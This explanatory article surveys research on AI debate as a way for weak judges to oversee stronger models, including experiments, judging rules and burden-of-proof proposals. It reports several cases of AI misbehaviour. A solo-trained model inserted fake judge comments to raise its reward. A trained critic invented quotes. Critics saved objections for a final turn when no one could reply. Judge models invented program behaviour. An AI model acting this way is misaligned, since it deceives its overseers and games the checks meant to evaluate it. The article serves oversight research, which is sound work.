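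In one debate, a critic helped the judge find a counterexample. The program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. It rejected sums that were too large, but at the lower end it rejected only those smaller than n. In a consultancy-style test without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs, found no mistake and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which for three nodes means 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The judge then made up a test with a sum below that minimum, traced the program through it, and saw that it tried to build an impossible tree.

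In another debate, with gpt-oss models, the critic named an input that broke the program. For n = 0, the correct output was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic wrongly said that the program would print 0, but its counterexample was real. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, though no such rule existed, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts to see whether the judges had done any checking of their own. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share with real checking fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates. The judge seems to have treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarize. In the three pairs that improved, the share was at least 88% in both formats. No person had checked Opus's labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few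 mislabeled transcripts could not explain a 51-point drop.

### Judges who believe a false one

Critics also rejected correct solutions, in at most 1.7% of the puzzle debates but 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher for programs because a wrong account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it, whereas an invented rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples. In one debate, the critic worked through a correct program step by step but left out a line that lowered a counter. When the first debater pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty steps.

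A judge can invent a counterexample on its own. In another debate, both debaters rightly said that a program was correct, but the judge decided that the program wrote to the wrong end of a list when a certain value was −1. A line just before this step ruled that case out. The judge had been instructed to look for a failing input itself. Simpler instructions raised the larger Qwen pair's consultancy scores and cut the advantage of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. Giving that pair a stronger judge, with the original instructions, cut the advantage to 3.3 points. Debate scores barely changed in either case, so the advantage depended mostly on how badly the judge did without a critic.

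Running the program would have settled all these disputes, but these judges could only read the code and try to predict what it would do. A language model that can't run programs has to check a counterexample through a chain of small steps, and it can get any of them wrong.

Judges did far worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases of a given kind that it recognized, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss pair, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Some of this gap would exist without the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems, which the judge would also find hard. But Elasky and his coauthors suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion, even though their instructions said to check it. This seems to conflict with the high rates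 of checking in the reviewed transcripts, but a judge may check only superficially and still end up agreeing with the critic.

The critic in these experiments was free to agree, and its instructions said that both debaters could win. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with verified quotes, objected that this was not adversarial debate and sounded more like a grader with some extra scaffolding. He argued that research on supervising AI systems should test debaters who are really opposed. He also pointed out that macro-F1 can favor debate for the wrong reason. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who accepts a random 50% of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90% scores 0.40.

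Elasky and his coauthors conceded the first point and said they planned to test debates with opposed rewards as well. On the second, they calculated that random guessing at the observed acceptance rates would produce a difference of only 0.01 for the larger Qwen pair, compared with the 0.14 they had measured. This answers the statistical objection. The first objection limits what the results can show, because a critic who is allowed to agree has no reason to make up a counterexample to a correct solution.

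They later added competition mathematics, where the results were weaker.

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate had a higher macro-F1 than consultancy for all three pairs, but only the first judge did better with a debate than with the solution alone. One-sided argument had misled the other two judges, and adding the critic recovered some or most of the macro-F1 they had lost.

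### Critics trained to win

Training can give the critic a reason to mislead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gains in judge accuracy from training debaters, on reading-comprehension questions with assigned sides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a model on difficult mathematics problems without assigned sides. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticizes her solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the share she loses. The judge stays fixed during training, so the debaters can discover its weaknesses.

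When Alice trained alone, she quickly began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge gave her higher and higher rewards while her answers got worse. When she trained against Bob, she did not develop this behavior, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

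Bob's criticisms were less impressive. At first he often admitted that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Sometimes he identified a step Alice had skipped, and sometimes he complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't say whether the numbers had to be real. When the judge could write only fifty words and had no hidden reasoning, Bob invented quotes from Alice's solution and claimed she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable. Replies had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where the critic had no incentive to bluff.

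Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob to 150 words because otherwise he wrote at length and won on almost every problem, whether he was right or wrong. The limit made the judge harder to fool, but it may exclude a true counterexample that takes more than 150 words to explain.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that the method hasn't necessarily failed if Bob lies. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, and Bob's job is to make sure that it can withstand any attack. This is reasonable as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on easier problems, and their critic learned to agree with a solution at first and denounce it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more right answers, yet the answers kept improving. False counterexamples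 are a more serious problem for a developer who wants to use the verdicts to decide whether a particular answer is safe to act on.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob by himself, rewarding him based on the true answers. He soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

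The question put to the judge may have made this harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a mistake in her reasoning doesn't settle that, since a faulty argument can still reach the right number. A judge who accepted Bob's objection still had to work out the answer without Alice's help. If the claim under debate had been that the solution contains no mistakes, one bad step would have been enough for Bob to win.

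## How a judge decides when neither side is refuted

Suppose Alice says that no input crashes a program and Bob says that some input does. If the debate ends without a crash or a proof, neither claim has been refuted, because inputs that ran normally are compatible with both. The judge still has to decide who gets the reward, so the result depends on the default verdict.

### An unrefuted argument stands

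Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and can object to its opponent's claims. The opponent then concedes or challenges each objection, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. If nobody challenges an objection although there is time for another round, the judge should assume that the judge would probably have accepted the conceded objections after hearing a debate about them, and that there is no obvious objection to anything else. In effect, an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it.

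As in the debate about the missing string, Alice can win with a false claim by dividing the inputs into cases if Bob can't tell which case contains the crash. But Bob could win in the same way with a long argument that some input must cause a crash. The rule favors the debater whose argument is harder to search, so it gives dishonest debaters a reason to use obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions were wrong about what the judge should infer. What the judge should infer from an objection depends on why the debater raised it, which in turn depends on what the judge will infer. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. Suppose it raises one that the honest debater has an 85% chance of defeating. The honest debater should concede the objection if doing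 so would leave it with a 90% chance of winning. The judge would then treat the objection as probably good, even though it is probably bad. If the judge learned to ignore concessions instead, conceding would not reduce a debater's chance of winning, and debaters would concede even more often.

An experiment's other rules also affect what the judge can infer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid debaters to concede, so the judge can't infer anything from the lack of a concession. The judge model in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) has instructions to consider arguments that a side has dropped. An argument may go unanswered because it is strong, or because the opponent ran out of space or thought it too weak to bother with.

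### What an opponent's silence proves

Letting every unanswered statement stand also rewards whoever speaks last. Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, called this a terrible rule for that reason. Paul Christiano replied with a rule that depends on how much of the debate is left:

- If no turns are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
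- If N + 1 turns are left and nobody challenges any statement, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended its statements in a debate of N turns.

Christiano added that the assumption would be false early in training. Even after training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to win by much in a debate of N turns. He said that what a judge can infer from this is an open research question.

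Demski worried that debaters would have no reason to support their claims. He imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and two AI systems that disagree about the sum of a long list. The first system answers 92. The second answers 91 and gives subtotals of 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. The first replies that its opponent is lying and refuses to give any subtotals, since the opponent could only use them to attack its answer. The judge trusts the first system more because the system that answers first can choose the true answer, so the first system wins.

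Christiano answered that his rule would give this debate to the second system because it justified its total, while the first system neither justified its own nor challenged either subtotal. A dishonest justification might succeed early in training, but opponents would learn to challenge it.

Demski also asked why the debaters should know how long the debate will last, and suggested ending it at random. If they know, a debater can say something indefensible on the last turn without risk, and on the turn before that, it can say something that takes more than one turn to expose. Christiano replied that debate doesn't seem to work that way. His rule needs a known length because it starts from what the judge can decide with no turns left and builds up from there. He said the judge shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" on the last turn unless Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. The judge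 should be unsure about anything else and carry that uncertainty back to the original question.

In the debate about the program, Christiano's rule favors Alice if Bob stays silent with turns remaining, and favors neither debater if he has no turns left. But the number of turns matters less for this claim than for the sum, because Bob needs only one turn to name an input. If he can't find one, more turns help him only if he can use the time to search.

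The judge therefore needs to know how likely Bob was to find a crash. Let q be the probability, before the debate, that some input crashes the program, and d the probability that Bob finds such an input if one exists. If he would always name an input he had found, then after his silence the probability of a crash is:

- q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The table shows the result for q = 50%. The first two values of d are success rates that models achieved on programs with known faults, so they probably overstate how well Bob would do.

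| Bob's chance of finding a crash if there is one | Probability of a crash after his silence |
|---|---|
| 9% (upper limit for models on REFUTE in early 2025) | 47.6% |
| 63.8% (average on VIBEPASS in 2026) | 26.6% |
| 95% (three independent attempts at the VIBEPASS rate) | 4.8% |
| 100% (a perfect search) | 0% |

### Following the judge's own belief

A judge could also ignore silence and pick whichever answer seems more likely after the debate. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in Demski's thread, suggested that the judge state a probability for each answer. If these are p₁ and p₂, the first debater's reward is p₁ − p₂ and the second's is p₂ − p₁.

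Demski had two objections to judges who simply report their beliefs. Early in training, such a judge gives poor feedback, because catching one debater in a lie doesn't show that the other's answer is right. Late in training, the judge has learned that the debater who answers first is usually right and may stop paying attention to criticism. Kosoy answered the second objection by assigning "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other in advance. For the first, Irving and colleagues had already suggested telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

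Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that a judge's belief can be far from the truth even when the judge calculates correctly and nobody says anything false. In their simplest model, called feature debate, the world is a list of features. The debaters see all of them and take turns revealing one at a time to the judge. After a fixed number of turns, the judge works out the probability of the claim, and the debater whose answer is closer to that probability wins.

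Suppose the program has ten possible inputs. Each input has a feature that is 1 if the input is harmless and 0 if it causes a crash. The judge thinks the two values are equally likely for each input. Alice correctly claims that all ten features are 1. Each debater can reveal five features.

1. Before the debate, the judge gives Alice's claim a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.
2. Alice reveals five harmless inputs.
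3. Bob spends his five turns on features that have nothing to do with the program.
4. Five inputs remain unknown, so the judge gives Alice's claim a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

Bob's false answer wins easily. If one input did cause a crash, he could prove it in a single turn, whereas Alice needs ten turns to prove her claim. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair. If the debaters could answer with any probability, both would do best to say 1/32, although the truth is 1.

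The judge wrongly treats the revealed features as if they were picked at random. Bob sees every feature, so a judge who took into account that Bob revealed no crash would be certain that Alice was right. If Bob could check only some of the inputs, the judge's probability that Alice is right should be between 1/32 and 1.

The judge's starting assumptions matter too. If each input had only a 1% chance of causing a crash, Alice's five turns would raise the probability of her claim to 0.99⁵, or about 95%, and she would win. Deciding by the judge's belief therefore favors the debater the judge already tended to agree with, unless the evidence outweighs those assumptions.

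In another example from Kovařík and Carey, the question is whether the number of 1s among ten features is odd or even (its parity). If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a single unknown feature keeps the probability at one half. Neither debater gains anything until all ten features are revealed, and the debater with the wrong answer won't help reveal them, so with five turns each, the debate ends in a tie. This happens because debaters can only reveal single features. A running tally like the one for the million test results would settle the question. Kovařík and Carey likewise expect debates to work better when debaters can make broader claims and have to stand by them.

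The judge can also be confident and still keep changing sides. Suppose all ten features are 1 but the judge expected each to be 1 with a probability of only 1%. The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of 9%, which rises to 92% after somebody reveals one feature and falls to 7% after the next. Whoever speaks last is then likely to win. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by changing the order in which the debaters speak, and distrusting the debate if their rewards change a lot.

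A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's turns. Bob might object that a line in the program divides by a variable and would crash if the variable were zero. Alice has to use a turn to show that an earlier line rules this out. If each of his objections takes her several turns to answer, she may still be answering them when the debate ends.

The judge's belief works better as a guide when the debaters present independent pieces of evidence for and against a claim, starting with the strongest. The judge can then sometimes stop early. Suppose Bob's latest piece of evidence halved the odds to 100 to 1 in Alice's favor, and he has three turns left. His remaining evidence is no stronger, so the odds can't fall below 12.5 to 1, and the judge can safely declare Alice the winner.

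### Rewarding a debater who shows that the question is too hard

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance, provided it can show that its ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every question by saying that nobody knows.

One example is a debate of 100 moves about who would win a board game with perfect play. Alice claims that the game will last too long for the debate to settle the question. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Alice's claim stands unless Bob wins within 100 moves, which would show that a short debate can settle the question.

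The possibility of a long game does not by itself justify ignorance. Professional games of Go hardly ever last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed games that last more than 10⁴⁷. Those long games don't matter if a player can win without entering them. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees in which one player wants a low score and the other a high one. The debaters can make only two moves to settle whether the first player can hold the score to 4 or less. In one tree, the first player can steer toward a score of 4 or 2, so the longer lines of play don't matter. In the other, the only way to avoid a long line leads to a score of 10. The answer then depends on moves that the debaters don't have time to make, and the player who wants a high score can prove this by steering toward the long line.

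In the program example, this rule favors whichever debater says the question can't be settled in the time available. Bob can refute this by naming a crashing input, and Alice can refute it with a proof the judge can check. If neither exists in a short enough form, the debater who admitted ignorance deserves to win. This would also help an honest debater who knows a crash exists but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent could no longer win just by pointing out that nobody has named the input.

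However, failing to settle a question in one debate is weaker evidence than losing the board game would be, unless the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues also point out that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. A developer would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but if Bob couldn't win by pointing out that Alice should have admitted ignorance, her failure to do so would be harder to notice.

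### Draws, penalties and "I don't know"

The simplest response to an undecided debate is to call it a draw. In the case of the program, a draw favors Bob, who would lose under a strict naming rule. If undecided debates end in draws, a debater who expects to lose has a reason to make the debate confusing. Barnes and colleagues listed forced draws among their concerns about dishonest strategies.

Penalizing both debaters would remove that incentive, but it could deter honest criticism. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later essay by Demski, quotes an argument by Vojtěch Kovařík about a debater who has noticed a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Suppose explaining the flaw raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the judge can follow, but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

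- If confusion leads to a draw worth 0, explaining the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 on average.
- If confusion counts as a loss for both, it is worth 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01.

The reward for saying nothing is 0, so the debater should explain the flaw under the first rule and keep quiet under the second. Kovařík concluded that unless the debaters' rewards are strictly opposed, they may share an interest in overlooking flaws.

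Under Demski's scoring, the judge evaluates each new statement as it is made. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous statement, and the opponent loses 2 points. A debater who concedes loses no points. In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill.

1. The first AI suggests buying a kitten.
2. The second replies that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2.
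3. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge is convinced again, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2.
4. The second AI concedes.

The penalty is set higher than the gain to discourage a debater from continuing with a lie in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each statement, and the opponent will expose the lie if the debate continues. If the penalty were only 1 point, equal to the gain, lying would still earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2 points, the average is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

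Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the same penalty could deter an honest debater from exposing a lie. If the liar has more than a 50% chance of finding a convincing reply, the honest debater should concede instead. And if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. Demski later admitted that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring.

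In the debate about the program, Demski's scoring gives Alice a slight advantage if she speaks first. Bob can't refute her claim without an input that is a counterexample, so he does best to concede. Both end with 0 points, and her answer is the only one left.

Shah also suggested letting the judge say "I don't know", in which case nobody gets a reward or the debaters split it. Demski had argued that an AI with no opponent would give the judge the most convincing argument it could find. Shah thought this was true only because the judge had to choose. If the judge could refuse, the AI would have to produce a witness, so a single AI could again be used for questions in NP. Demski wasn't persuaded, since a judge can also be wrong about when to refuse. He imagined an AI that proposes travel routes to a person who approves any route described as "peaceful" without checking how long it is.

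If nobody finds a crash, a judge who says "I don't know" favors neither Alice nor Bob in that debate. Over many debates, however, this rule discourages claims like Alice's. Even if her claims are always true, she gets a reward only when she can prove them, while Bob gets one whenever he names a crashing input.

Judges can also use this verdict for parts of a debate, so that one unresolved point doesn't have to make the whole debate a draw. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) marks each objection and its reply as a win for the objection, a win for the reply, or unresolved.

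### How often language models refuse to decide

All this assumes that judges will say when they don't know. Language models often pick a side anyway.

People do use ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The median share of ties for a pair of models was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs of similar quality, so people called more ties when the choice was harder.

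The language-model judge in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) compared two continuations of a text and could answer that they were about equally good, which it did in 0.3% of cases. The researchers asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as a tie if the verdicts disagreed, as they did for 22.8% of pairs. The judge almost never declared a tie itself, though it was often undecided in the sense that the order could change its answer.

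Asking for a confidence score does not solve the problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed several models' preferences in about 24% to 45% of cases. In around three quarters of these, the model was more than 95% confident both times. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge calls each debater correct or incorrect with at least 50% confidence, so the closest it can come to "I don't know" is a verdict at 50%. The order test suggests that such a judge may report high confidence even when its verdict is unstable.

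In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models evidence about factual claims and allowed four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The dataset labelled 150 claims "conflicting evidence", but a panel of three models picked a side on 18.7% of these, and four newer models did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

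The panel made similar mistakes when evidence was missing, picking a side on 6 of the 35 claims (17%) that the dataset labeled as lacking evidence. The sample is small, so the percentage is imprecise. These claims are closer to the debate in which nobody has found a crash.

The models picked a side less often when Xu's prompt explained when to use "conflicting", forbade them to turn such cases into a refutation, and gave three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the newer models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Some models also seemed to detect a conflict but not report it in their verdict. When Xu asked in a separate conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. No one has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting"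 labels, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable verdicts.

A judge can also be right to pick a side when neither is refuted. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately and gave the same score to both answers in 3,662 pairs where one was better. When it then compared the answers directly and could call a tie, it picked one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. The model could detect a difference that its separate scores did not show. A debate judge who calls a draw too easily could likewise miss useful evidence.

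*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people disagree, both by asking the models directly and by having them judge debates. The models often stayed neutral when they answered but usually took a side as judges, even though they could call a tie. Changing which models debated had little effect on how often a judge stayed neutral. If a judge has a fixed tendency to take sides, the default verdict may depend more on the choice of judge than on the debate.

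### Presumptions set in advance

A developer can instead decide before the debate who wins if the judge remains unsure. Lawyers and debaters call this a presumption. The English logician Richard Whately gave the classic account in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). In his view, a presumption in favor of a claim means that the claim stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it, whether or not it is probably true. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever disputes the claim. For example, a court presumes that a defendant is innocent, whatever share of defendants are guilty. Whately also thought there was a presumption in favor of existing institutions, because change is not good in itself.

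Whately's presumption for whatever already exists could favor either debater on the same claim about software, such as the claim that no input crashes a program. If a hospital already uses the program, Bob would have to give a reason to remove it, but if the hospital is still thinking of installing it, Alice would have to give a reason to trust it.

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that in American policy debate, the affirmative team has to prove the proposition and in return gets the first and last speeches. The burden of proof is therefore on Bob if the proposition is that the program can crash, and on Alice if it is that the program can't. Neither team can introduce new arguments in the final four speeches. The post recommends a similar rule for AI debate, where critics have learned to save their best objection for the last turn.

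In a reply, Ethan Elasky suggested letting either debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. A debater who didn't would presumably have little more to say, so the judge could learn more from silence. David Africa, a former champion debater, warned that extra roles and rules would make debates harder to analyze in theory and might weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

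Kenton and colleagues tell the judge of mathematical debates that Alice may use standard undergraduate results without proving them. If she relies on an advanced result without proving it completely, the judge must count her solution as incorrect, because she may have invented the result. This presumption favors Bob, who doesn't need to show that the result is false. Alice can therefore lose with the right final answer, although the instructions also make the verdict depend only on whether that answer is right.

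A fixed starting point makes a judge's rulings more consistent. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had language models referee the same 378 moves in a simulated crisis more than once. When the models adjusted a difficulty level taken from a rulebook, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed between runs. When they set the difficulty themselves, 14% to 16% changed. The dice rolls were the same each time, so the changes came from the judges. Epstein also let the members of a four-model panel abstain when their confidence was too low, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The experiment measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right, and a bad presumption would also produce consistent verdicts.

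A better reason for a presumption is that one kind of error costs more than the other. American criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, largely because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs L and wrongly rejecting it costs D. If the claim has probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average and rejecting it costs pD. The judge should therefore accept the claim only if:

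- p > L / (L + D)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in most civil cases. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, though courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.

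If installing a program that crashes is 50 times as bad as rejecting one that doesn't, a hospital should accept Alice's claim only if its probability is above 50/51, or about 98%. Starting from even odds, if one opponent with a 63.8% chance of finding a crash when one exists reports none, the probability of her claim rises to only 73%. Passing the threshold would take four such opponents searching independently, or 42 if each had only a 9% chance. Copies of one model tend to miss the same inputs, so the number needed could be much higher.

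Wrong decisions have different effects during training. Rewarding a false claim teaches a debater to lie, but the debater also learns to avoid true claims if they go unrewarded. A presumption against unproved universal claims could still be useful if debaters responded by claiming only what they can support. Instead of saying that no input crashes the program, Alice could say that she tested 10,000 random inputs and none caused a crash. The judge can rerun the tests, and if the result holds, it is good evidence that fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000 cause a crash, although an untested input could still cause one.
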